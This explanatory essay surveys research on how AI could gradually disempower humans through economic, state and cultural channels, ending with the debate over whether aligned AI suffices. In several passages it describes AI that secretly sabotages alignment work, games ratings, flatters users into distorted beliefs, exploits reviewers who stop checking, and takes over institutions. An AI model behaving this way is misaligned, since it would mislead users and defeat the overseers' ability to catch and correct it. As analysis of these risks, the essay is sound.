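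The group becomes worse off in absolute terms if the richer part of the economy bids up the price of something the group needs. Suppose the group originally spent 13 of its 52 on housing and rents triple along with output. Housing now takes 39 of its 51, leaving 12 for everything else, down from 39. Other goods would have to become about 70 per cent cheaper to compensate. Kulveit and colleagues think that entertainment and some drugs could become abundant while AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. They also fear that firms would stop maintaining supply chains for human necessities if other business paid better.

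### Who owns the machines

In the example, all 300 units of income still go to people. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if human work becomes worthless and AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which people own and can have AI invest for them. Some people would end up with nearly everything and most would have little, but humanity as a whole would keep its economic power.

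Davidson also considers what would happen if AI systems did earn wages. Competition among copies of the same software might push their pay down to what it costs to run them. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $3, it is profitable to run more copies, which lowers the price of the work until AI systems have little left to save. A shortage of computer chips could keep the price of the work up, but then chip owners could charge more. If AI systems still earned a lot, governments could tax that income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

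Taxation would work in the example too. A tax of 21 per cent on all capital income, paid out to the group, would double the group's income to 102. A tax of about 43 per cent would raise it to 156 and restore the group's original share of 52 per cent. The calculation assumes that the tax doesn't reduce output or drive owners abroad, but it shows that an economy this productive could afford to support everyone.

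This objection exposes a gap in the economic argument. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people might live on capital income or government payments, and that most of the existing debate is about power concentration. They add that AI systems could gain a great deal of power at the expense of all humans. Falling wages alone do not cause this, so something else has to move wealth or control from the owners to AI systems.

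AI systems could acquire legal rights to own property and keep what they earn. Davidson doubts that competition would lead to this, because an owner can let an AI make money without supervision and still own the proceeds. He thinks people might grant such rights out of sympathy for the AI systems they use. Suppose AI systems owned 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvested their whole return of 10 per cent a year, while people spent half of theirs. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 99 years, as would the automated firms in the earlier selection example when their growth is held to 10 per cent. A 50 per cent tax on the AI systems' income would stop their share from growing, if people still had the political power to collect it.

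AI systems could also gain control without owning anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to make more and more decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, and to choose products for consumers, too quickly and on too large a scale for people to check. The members of a pension fund might still legally own its assets while its AI managers invested the money in projects the members would reject. Those managers would be failing their principals, so this route to control requires misaligned AI, although the AI systems would not have to plot against anyone.

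Davidson tries to make the strongest case he can for such an outcome. In his scenario, about 20 companies develop leading AI models, and hundreds more adapt them for sale. Users slowly accept that an AI may sometimes pursue its own preferences, even when doing so achieves nothing they value, and they avoid products that warn them about where this is heading. People who object use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so they fall behind economically. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. It still relies on misaligned products and a large change in what people believe, and neither follows from the loss of wages. Overall, he sees gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way to think about misalignment and power concentration.

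Even if concentration is the likelier result, most people would then depend on whoever can tax the owners. With the 43 per cent tax in the example, two thirds of the group's income would come from the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes depends on them, and that dependence reverses when citizens live on government payments.

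### Why rulers need citizens

Kulveit and colleagues think a democratic state's dependence on its people may matter even more than elections, and dictatorships depend on their people too. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that rulers' need for money, labour and soldiers helped make states more inclusive. A government that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

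Automation would affect this loop most directly through taxes. As AI systems produce more of a country's output, the government can raise more of its revenue from AI companies and loses less if its citizens are poorly educated or unwell. It also has less reason to fear that citizens will stop cooperating, whereas today even tax collection relies mostly on people paying without being forced.

Soldiers and police restrain a government because they might stage a coup if it treats them or their families too badly. They can also refuse, individually or as whole units, to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would have no relatives in the crowd, and a machine that reliably obeys its commander would not refuse. AI could also help the police predict unrest and stop a protest before it starts. If the commander is the principal, single-AI alignment aims for perfect obedience, so better alignment could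 leave citizens with less protection.

Laws also work partly through people, since an official who thinks a rule is unfair in a particular case can often apply it leniently. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems that write and interpret laws would remove this discretion and make the law too complicated for people to follow without AI help.

Rulers would have several reasons to automate. AI officials work around the clock and, if the ruler can control them, don't take bribes or build up power of their own. A state that kept human officials and soldiers might also fall behind its rivals. Automation could be popular at first if it reduced crime, raised revenue and sped up public services. In relative political disempowerment, elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for policy proposals and legal interpretation, and voters have little effect on either. In absolute political disempowerment,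 the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a threat.

Explicit influence, such as voting, can protect people whom a government does not need. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet many democracies serve them well because they vote. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and the state needs those workers. Nobody knows whether votes would protect a population in which hardly anyone was useful to the state.

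Davidson accepts much of the political argument but asks why the people at the top would lose power too. He argues that the humans who formally control the state would keep control unless their AI systems were misaligned. He calls the result gradual power concentration. Unlike a coup, it would only require leaders and owners to let markets and institutions take their course. He also thinks that ordinary people could oversee a complicated government if each had an AI that represented their political interests.

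### States that live from oil

No country has replaced its people with machines, but some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens. Political scientists call these rentier states because they live on rents, meaning income from owning a resource such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues think these states have been less responsive to their people, as their argument about taxes implies. Citizens who pay no tax take less interest in politics, and oil money lets a ruler buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

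The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments keep taxes low and spend freely on patronage, they can afford larger security forces, and their people are less likely to move into the educated, specialised jobs that often encourage demands for democracy.

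But comparisons between countries can mislead. A badly run dictatorship may fail to develop other industries, which makes it look dependent on oil even if oil did nothing to create the dictatorship. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, some starting in the nineteenth century. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Many of their tests even suggested that resources had helped democracy.

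Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. During the 1970s, governments took control of the industry and began to receive the money themselves. This plausibly reconciles the results, although a theory that holds only after a certain date has fewer cases to support it.

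If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. A government that owned or heavily taxed its country's AI companies would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. A government whose citizens bought AI from foreign companies would lose taxes on wages and gain little. It would be poorer and weaker, and would still need whatever its people could contribute.

The finding is also about dictatorships that remained in place. It gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to break down when a new source of money appears. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Oil is therefore a weak guide to how AI would affect today's democracies, and a somewhat better guide to how AI would help rulers who are already unaccountable.

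Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) nevertheless make the comparison with oil central to their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose the incentive to invest in ordinary people. They also predict "pyramid replacement", in which firms first stop hiring for junior posts and then lay off people at successively higher levels. Because machines and capital would matter more than talent, people born without wealth might no longer be able to work their way up, and today's distribution of power could become permanent.

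In the essay that began the series, Drago put the probability of artificial general intelligence within 20 years at over 90 per cent. He meant an autonomous system better than humans at most economically valuable work. He expected the outcome to become fixed one to five years after such systems became cheap, reliable and widely available. The evidence from oil supports the incentive he describes in some countries, but not this timetable. Some oil states still provide generous public services after decades in which they could have neglected their citizens. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the usual account of the resource curse. Another objected that AI able to run a whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control, which would make lost jobs a secondary concern.

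The comparison could also understate the danger. Even the richest oil states need people to guard the palace, run the ministries and drill the wells, though some hire many of them from abroad. Oil money replaces only citizens' taxes, while AI might also replace their work and military service. A ruler with oil money still has to worry about whether the army will obey, so we can't learn from any existing state how a ruler would behave without that worry.

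## Culture, public debate and the spread of failure between institutions

A ruler who no longer needed his citizens might still treat them well because he and his officials believed they should. Such beliefs are part of a society's culture, meaning the ideas, habits, stories and norms that people learn from one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture, like the economy and the state, has served people partly because it has depended on them, and that AI could end this dependence too.

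### Ideas that needed human carriers

Natural selection can act on ideas as well as on AI systems, so ideas that spread well become common even if they are false or harmful. But until now every idea has needed living people to carry it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost died out. Communities whose beliefs left them poor or defenceless also tended to decline relative to their neighbours.

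The harm a practice does to its followers has never been a strict check on its spread. Duelling and foot-binding lasted for centuries because they harmed people without ruining the societies that practised them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that machines will weaken this check further. AI systems can write articles and songs, other systems can choose which ones to recommend, and new models can learn from the results. An idea could then keep spreading even if it harmed the people who believed it. Competition between societies would also offer less protection. If machines did the work and the fighting, a society whose members had stopped working or having children could remain as rich and well armed as any other.

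Experiments suggest that AI can already change what people think. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, cites one by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one position shifted their own stated views towards that position. In another, with 900 participants, Salvi and colleagues found that giving GPT-4 personal details such as a person's age and education raised the odds of agreement with its arguments by more than 80 per cent. If half would otherwise have agreed, that increase would bring the share to about 64 per cent.

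Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect two effects on public debate. Many people who rely on a few similar models may draw on a narrower range of ideas, while assistants that remember their users and try to please them may harden each user's existing opinions. Both can happen at once, because people can disagree more stubbornly while using the same few arguments. A newspaper's rivals can publicly attack a misleading article, but they can't do the same with a misleading chatbot answer because only the user sees it.

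The size of these effects is less clear. *Memetic Capture* (2026) states that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised political debate and shifted elections. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude from the evidence on social media that fears about "filter bubbles" were overstated, because algorithms had little effect compared with other influences and people are more politically segregated in person than online. Chatbots may be more persuasive than a news feed because they can answer a user's particular doubts, but a change of opinion after one conversation is weak evidence that a whole culture will turn against its members' interests.

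### Whether the audience can keep culture on course

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that the old constraint on culture would no longer hold if human work became worthless, but he points out that people would still be the main audience. If they had most of the money, they would decide which books, films and AI companions sold, and few would pay for an ideology that called for their own extinction. People would also prefer to deal with AI systems that benefited them, which would put some pressure on the ideas that AI systems pass to one another. Some products would exploit people's weaknesses, as Davidson thinks TikTok already does. But the victims would visibly do badly and lose status, and others, including the next generation, would copy the people who were flourishing.

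Davidson says this argument is not conclusive. It works best when harm appears quickly and has an obvious cause. It works less well for smoking, because lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, and generations of smokers took up the habit before doctors had proved the link. Smoking eventually declined in many countries, which supports Davidson, but that took medical research, taxes and advertising bans as well as the example of healthy non-smokers.

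Culture also shapes what an audience wants. Someone who grows up with an AI companion may learn from it what a good friendship is like, and see no loss where her grandparents would see one. She could be right, but her satisfaction would be poor evidence that the product had served her well, because the product helped set the standard she judges it by.

Copying successful people can even make matters worse if they succeed at everyone else's expense. In Davidson's own scenario of gradual disempowerment, the heaviest users of AI get ahead, which makes them look like the people to copy, while humanity as a whole loses control of resources. These users justify this by saying that events 20 years away do not matter.

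On the other hand, cheap production helps people who want to resist. If AI makes it almost free to make an entertaining film, a small group with little money can compete with a large company, and viewers who prefer films that serve their interests should be able to find some. Davidson's whole reply assumes that people keep most of the wealth and their legal protections, and he agrees that the danger would be much greater if they lost them. His cultural argument therefore depends on his economic one.

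### Institutions built for human volume

AI can also affect public life by producing more material than institutions can handle. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe governing as a loop with three stages. People send demands and information to an institution, officials turn these into decisions, and the institution explains the decisions so that people can challenge them. The loop corrects mistakes only if each stage can keep up with the one before.

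The first stage used to be manageable because writing a complaint or a comment on a planned law took time and effort. Most people wrote few of them, and officials could treat a long, careful letter as a sign that its author cared. AI removes most of that effort. A million letters can overwhelm an agency that has to read them all, even if every letter is polite and truthful and the agency has checked that a real citizen sent it. This is another collective action problem, in which people compete for officials' limited attention.

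In the best example that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give, activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records after the 2020 American election, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. This did not involve AI, but with AI, far fewer activists could do the same.

Journalists and governments face a similar problem, because a fake takes less work to make than to check. In January 2024, automated phone calls imitating President Biden's voice told an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire to save their vote for November instead of voting in the primary. Investigators in several states had to trace the source. In March 2022, a crude video appeared to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, and his government had to refute it in the first weeks of the Russian invasion. People exposed both fakes quickly,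 so the cases are better evidence that checking takes work than that the public can no longer find the truth. AI systems that refused to impersonate politicians would have prevented both, but even honest material can arrive faster than anyone can check it.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for evidence that such floods have begun. They considered 2,288 services across 12 countries and found 84 cases in which a service was receiving more requests, or more complicated ones, and officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. In 58 of those cases, officials blamed AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. Australia's government has considered reintroducing fees for freedom of information requests because of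 a wave of AI-written ones. In almost all 84 cases, people used a language model to write the text and did the rest by hand.

Officials can be wrong about the cause, and a struggling office may use AI as an excuse. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much AI contributed to the increases they plotted, only some of which began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. But many offices run close to capacity, so even a modest contribution could matter. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 claims a month and receives 950. If claims rise by 55 per cent, it will receive about 1,470 a month, and after a year it will have a backlog of nearly six months' work.

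Some of these new claims must come from people who were always entitled to a benefit but were put off by the forms. AI gives them more influence over the state, but they could lose it again if the state protects itself badly. Schmitz and colleagues think governments will probably be able to stop most floods, but the fastest methods, such as fees and mandatory in-person appointments, keep out people with little money or time. An agency could instead use AI to sort the requests, but the sorting system would then determine whom officials listen to, and its errors could silence some groups more than others.

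AI can also damage the last stage of the loop if it makes the decisions. A court can question an official under oath about why she refused a benefit. An AI system can produce reasons, but nobody can yet reliably check whether those reasons led to its decision. It may also make millions of decisions, and its developer may keep the details secret. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think better alignment research could make the stated reasons more trustworthy. They don't think it would stop floods of requests, because an agent that sends a well-founded complaint for its user is behaving as it should.

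### Whether people can still catch mistakes

Failures get corrected only if someone notices them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is happening to people who supervise AI agents. An agent may ask for approval so often that its user stops reading the requests. Developers come to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and gradually become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a loop that could reinforce itself without any company intending it. If AI companies train their models on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim,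 and such summaries will make the next mistake harder to notice.

A hypothetical example shows why better agents may not solve the problem. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 actions a day, 1 in 50 is wrong, and she catches 80 per cent of the errors, so she misses an average of 0.4 a day. A better agent makes an error only once in 200 actions but takes 1,000 actions a day. The reviewer now has to skim and catches only 40 per cent of the errors, so she misses 3 a day. The error rate after review has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent of actions, which is an improvement if small errors are all that matters, but the larger number of missed errors makes the new arrangement worse if any one of them could be a disaster.

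*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's studies. Its evidence includes developers' own accounts of boredom and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The loop through training is a hypothesis. Critics might also expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives its user a page to judge, while an agent acts, often faster than the user can follow. They think employers could preserve people's skills by having them regularly work without AI, and could plant known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Firms under pressure from faster rivals may be unwilling to spend time on either measure.

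In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not do the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. An employer therefore could not judge the quality of a review from the reviewer's activity or confidence. The study does not show whether using agents had made people worse at supervising them.

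Personal advice is a different test of judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Because transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user sending a message Claude had written and later saying "it wasn't me".

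| Finding by Sharma and colleagues | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | below 1% |

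Claude usually distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them. In some of the worst conversations, it agreed that family members or intelligence services were conspiring against someone. Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them each day. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret taking advice may never go back and say so. An AI model graded the conversations, and over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

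Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though different kinds of users may have begun to leave ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This counts against Davidson's view that customers will steer AI towards what is good for them, at least when they rate it immediately. The regret that some users later expressed supports his view, because they had noticed the harm, but a company that trains on immediate ratings would not learn from it.

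These rates are weak evidence about people's collective influence. A person's judgement can survive a conversation with AI even as her vote and her work lose their power, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude most loss of skill, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars because of GPS. They do suggest how individual judgement and collective influence might be connected. Before AI replaces workers, people who work with AI will compete with people who work without it. If the first group produces more but its work reflects human values less faithfully, competition could spread that kind of work through the economy and culture. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening.

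### How one failure can feed another

Kulveit and colleagues think that failures in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another. For example, AI companies with large profits could pay for lobbying and for media that praise AI. Voters might then accept looser rules, which would increase the profits. *Memetic Capture* describes a similar circle and argues that it starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they govern by. But a circle can start in any of the three. The lobbying example starts with money, and in a dictatorship the circle might start with an automated police force.

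An invented example shows how links can turn problems that would fade into one that grows. Let *x* measure how far a system has moved away from serving people, with 0 meaning no deviation. Left alone, each system corrects itself, and its deviation shrinks at a rate of 0.10 a year. But it is also pushed up by 0.06 times the deviation of each other system:

dxᵢ/dt = −0.10xᵢ + 0.06 × (sum of the other systems' deviations).

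If *n* systems start with the same deviation, they all change at a net rate of −0.10 + 0.06(*n* − 1) a year.

| Illustrative case | Net rate per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | −0.10 | Deviation halves in about 7 years |
| Two systems, coupling 0.06 | −0.04 | Halves in about 17 years |
| Three systems, coupling 0.06 | +0.02 | Doubles in about 35 years |
| Three systems, coupling 0.04 | −0.02 | Halves in about 35 years |

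With a coupling of 0.06, any two of the systems would recover if coupled only to each other, but the three together do not. The failure can also be hard to see at first for someone watching only one system. Suppose the economy starts with a deviation of 3 and the state and culture with none. After ten years, the economy's deviation has fallen to 1.6, but the other two have each risen to 1.0. The economy keeps improving until about year 15, and then all three get worse.

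Nobody has measured these coefficients, and there is no agreed unit for how far a culture has moved away from serving people. The three systems in the example recover if the coupling is below 0.05 and fail if it is above, so we cannot tell from the example which will happen in reality. Even good measurements might not settle this soon, because change is slow near the threshold. At a coupling of 0.049 the deviation would shrink by about 2 per cent in ten years, and at 0.051 it would grow by about 2 per cent. *Near critical interior dynamics in a model of state society interaction* (2026) reports similar slowness in a mathematical model of the balance between a state and its society. As their interaction approaches a critical strength, the forces that restore the balance weaken and disturbances fade slowly.

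The example also assumes that every link makes things worse, although links between institutions often correct failures. Voters who lose their jobs may elect a government that taxes those who gained, and journalists may expose a corrupt ministry. Suppose the coupling stays at 0.06, but trouble in the economy pushes the state to serve people better. Reversing that one link out of six lets all three systems recover, eventually at a rate of 0.04 a year.

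In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička makes this objection to Kulveit and colleagues in general terms. He argues that they describe only feedback that increases the danger and imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and fight over AI, perhaps long before it can do everything they fear. Expectations alone can change events, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make customers withdraw their money and bring it down. He is right that resistance deserves more attention, although Kulveit and colleagues consider corrections such as redistribution. But resistance may not help, since Jedlička himself expects sudden breaks as well as reversals, and a government frightened by unrest might automate its police sooner.

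Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that one part of society has often made up for failures in another. When the rich captured a government, mass movements and the threat of unrest could restore some balance. When a state became more oppressive, its need for workers and taxpayers limited how oppressive it could become. They worry that AI will weaken people's economic, political, military and cultural influence all at once, leaving fewer ways to compensate. How serious this is depends on which kinds of influence disappear first. If machines could do their work, workers could no longer free a captured parliament by striking, but voters still could if elections remained fair and enough people recognised the problem.

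## Whether aligned AI systems would be enough

Voters could recognise a slow loss of influence more easily if each had an honest AI system working on their behalf. Researchers disagree about whether such systems would be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, partly because they predict different outcomes and partly because they mean different things by "aligned".

### Four meanings of "aligned"

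Suppose a retired teacher asks an AI system to increase the value of her savings. A system that only obeys instructions might put her money into a fund that reports false profits, because the reported value would go up. A system that serves her intention would avoid the fund, since it knows she wants money she can spend. It might still choose a company that is polluting her town's water, if that company pays the most and she has made clear that she doesn't want to hear about such things. A system that serves her long-term interests would tell her about the pollution anyway, but it might move her money to a company that pollutes somebody else's town. A system that serves everyone's interests would avoid that company too.

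Each of these standards rules out more failures than the one before, but they can conflict. An adviser that protects the teacher's long-term interests may have to go against her instructions. Großmann cites work by Jha and colleagues showing that improving alignment in one sense can worsen it in another.

The table shows which failures could still happen if every AI system perfectly met the standard at the top of the column.

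| Failure | Obeys instructions | Serves its principal's intention | Serves its principal's long-term interests | Serves everyone's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent closes complaints unanswered to reduce their number | Yes | No | No | No |
| A chatbot flatters a user who wants flattery | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Competitors race and all end up worse off | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they can make binding agreements | No, if the agents agree on the facts |
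| A cartel overcharges its customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owners prosper while people without property lose income and influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the agents weigh people's interests |
| An action does harm that nobody could have foreseen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI systems that served everyone's interests would prevent most of these failures, but buyers have little reason to pay for them. A shipping company will normally choose an AI that works for the company over one that gives equal weight to its rivals. Even a system that served everyone could do harm by accident. In an example from Großmann, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, and a dangerous germ later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction.

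The dispute is therefore mainly about AI systems that serve the intentions or the long-term interests of their principals. In a comment under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit said that by "aligned" he roughly means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and doesn't get conflicts between those wants egregiously wrong. He agreed that the problem would disappear if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Tom Davidson disagreed with him about more than the definition, replying that even with Kulveit's more modest kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

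### Why Davidson thinks two familiar risks cover the problem

Davidson argues that every convincing version of gradual disempowerment either depends on misaligned AI or leaves a small group of people in power. He accepts that all humans could lose power even if alignment were solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

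This is a personal guess, made after a couple of days' work. Even a tenth of a large risk can be large. If the familiar risks had a probability of 20 per cent, the remaining one would have a probability of 2 per cent. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as large as the biggest ones, and Davidson accepted the point.

Davidson's main reason is that only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If they had aligned AI, each could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser where the competition was heading, and they would also have their wealth and formal authority. He finds no convincing concrete example of competitive pressure strong enough to make such people give up control of their own future. At worst, he suggests, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems compete, and come out later to control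 whatever those systems have won.

He expects agreement to be fairly easy because the same parties would deal with one another repeatedly. In an invented example, two countries decide each year whether to hold back or race. Each gains 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Both countries value a benefit next year at 90 per cent of its value this year, so if both hold back for ever, the result is worth 30 to each.

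Suppose one country cheats, and the other starts racing permanently once it finds out. Cheating is worth 28.7 if detection takes six years, which is less than a country gets by staying honest, but 30.9 if detection takes seven, which is more. The agreement therefore depends on how quickly each side can detect cheating. It also depends on the honest country having later years in which to respond, and there might be none if a short lead let one country dominate for good.

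Davidson himself points out that detection could be hard. One country's AI might have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to be sure that nothing was hidden in it. The second country would probably refuse for fear that the inspecting AI would leak its secrets, so somebody would have to verify each AI before it could verify the other.

He also thinks there will be time to respond. A sudden takeover might leave no chance to act, whereas people could watch gradual disempowerment develop, learn how it works and use AI to counter it. He concludes that much of the work can wait. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would damage the means of correcting it, so that people might understand the problem only after losing the power to solve it. Their concern applies more to some kinds of influence than to others. A legislature can restore a tax a few years after abolishing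 it, but taking power back from an automated army would be much harder.

Davidson also does not regard handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he compares leaving them in charge with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If AI systems were better informed and cared about what people want, excluding them from decisions could be a grave mistake. This is a fair criticism of anyone who measures disempowerment by counting the decisions that machines make. A patient who lets a good surgeon operate has not lost control of her life, as long as she could have refused.

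### Whether AI could stay half-aligned

The kind of gradual disempowerment that differs most from other risks requires AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. Davidson doubts they would stay that way, because companies could have millions of AI systems work on alignment during the years when society was changing, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If those systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would help align the next one better. If they secretly sabotaged the work, people would face the classic danger of AI that deceives them to gain power.

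The systems could also do only what earns them a good rating, neither helping with alignment nor obstructing it. Davidson expects people would probably notice this and try to fix it, although the attempt might produce AI that seeks power.

This argument assumes that alignment research can keep up with the problem. Davidson admits that alignment may become harder as AI systems become more intelligent and take on more complicated work. If each generation of AI systems removed half of the flaws it inherited, but its harder tasks doubled the number that remained, millions of researchers would make no progress. He also admits that people might find a technical solution and then choose not to use it.

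Kulveit's co-author put most weight on that last possibility. He expected safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones, so competition would keep people from using methods they already had. Researchers often call the disadvantage of making a system aligned an alignment tax. Davidson could count this outcome as a case of misaligned AI, while the co-author could count the same outcome as a case in which solving alignment was not enough. Further alignment research would help there only if it made aligned systems cheaper or better. Otherwise, the competitors would all need a reason to accept the disadvantage together.

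### Would people listen to a truthful adviser?

One person who defended *Gradual Disempowerment* in the discussion agreed that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers. Davidson found this a good point. He thought AI advisers were less likely to fall short in warning that everyone would die than in warning of a future much worse than it could have been.

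Even a leader who gets a clear warning and believes it may not change course. The co-author imagined someone who accepts a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for 100 years, after which his AI takes over and does as it pleases. A truthful adviser would describe the bargain accurately, and the leader might still take it. The more people accept such bargains, the harder it becomes for others to refuse, because anyone who wants influence in the distant future must first stay competitive in the near future. Davidson answered that the leader could hand over to an AI that shared his aims. That is a good answer if such an AI costs no more and performs as well, so this argument also depends on the size of the alignment tax.

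*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its answers determine how quickly this happens. Suppose a minister checks every recommendation at first, then checks 5 per cent fewer each week because she finds nothing wrong. After a year, she is checking about 7 per cent of them. A test before the system's release might correctly show that no single answer could do much harm if the minister checks it, but that result may not hold once she has mostly stopped checking.

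None of this would matter if the adviser stayed truthful, but she would be slow to notice if an update made it less so. A head of government with a large staff could at least judge advisers by their record. Truthful advisers would also have to compete for users, who may reward flattery, as the ratings studied by Sharma and colleagues suggest.

### Whom an institution's AI would serve

In his most distinctive reply, Kulveit assumes that the principal of an AI system working for an institution will be the institution itself rather than the people nominally in charge of it. He thinks the head of a large company or state often already serves it more than they control it.

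It isn't enough to say that a government's AI is aligned. He gives the example of the US government. If its AI systems serve the state as a whole, they could end up running it while officials merely approve their decisions. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. These questions are hard to answer if the state's purposes are clear. But a state has many purposes, and officials, courts and voters interpret them in different ways. A person can tell her AI what she meant, but an AI that serves a state needs a rule for deciding whose interpretation counts, and whoever writes that rule gains a great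 deal of power.

Kulveit supports his view with the example of the British monarchy. Britain's tax authority descends from customs services dating from about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what these services collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has very little influence over it. People could lose control of an automated economy in a similar way, even if their names remained on its accounts and laws.

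One commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and in France Louis XVI was executed. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who resisted. By this analogy, AI systems would violently take over some countries and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to the classic story of AI takeover.

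Persuasion also helped shift power. The French court read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges, because few of its defenders were as witty. The commenter thought AI would make such persuasion less effective, since defenders of human power could produce equally entertaining work with a small share of society's resources. The history supports Kulveit's claim that formal power can become empty, but gives less support to the idea that this would happen without anyone noticing or resisting. In every case, the power also went to other people.

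The co-author objected more broadly that Davidson examined the economy, culture and the state one at a time, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that failures in one make the others worse. The co-author worried most that people would come to believe it was good to hand power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson asked why three systems that now serve people reasonably well would not keep each other doing so. But he accepted that ordinary economic competition could make handing over control more popular even before people lost their wealth.

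### Großmann's warning about hindsight

Großmann makes the most general case against relying on alignment. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, he argues that the term has no settled meaning, that nobody can guarantee alignment in an open-ended environment, and that aligned systems could still harm society.

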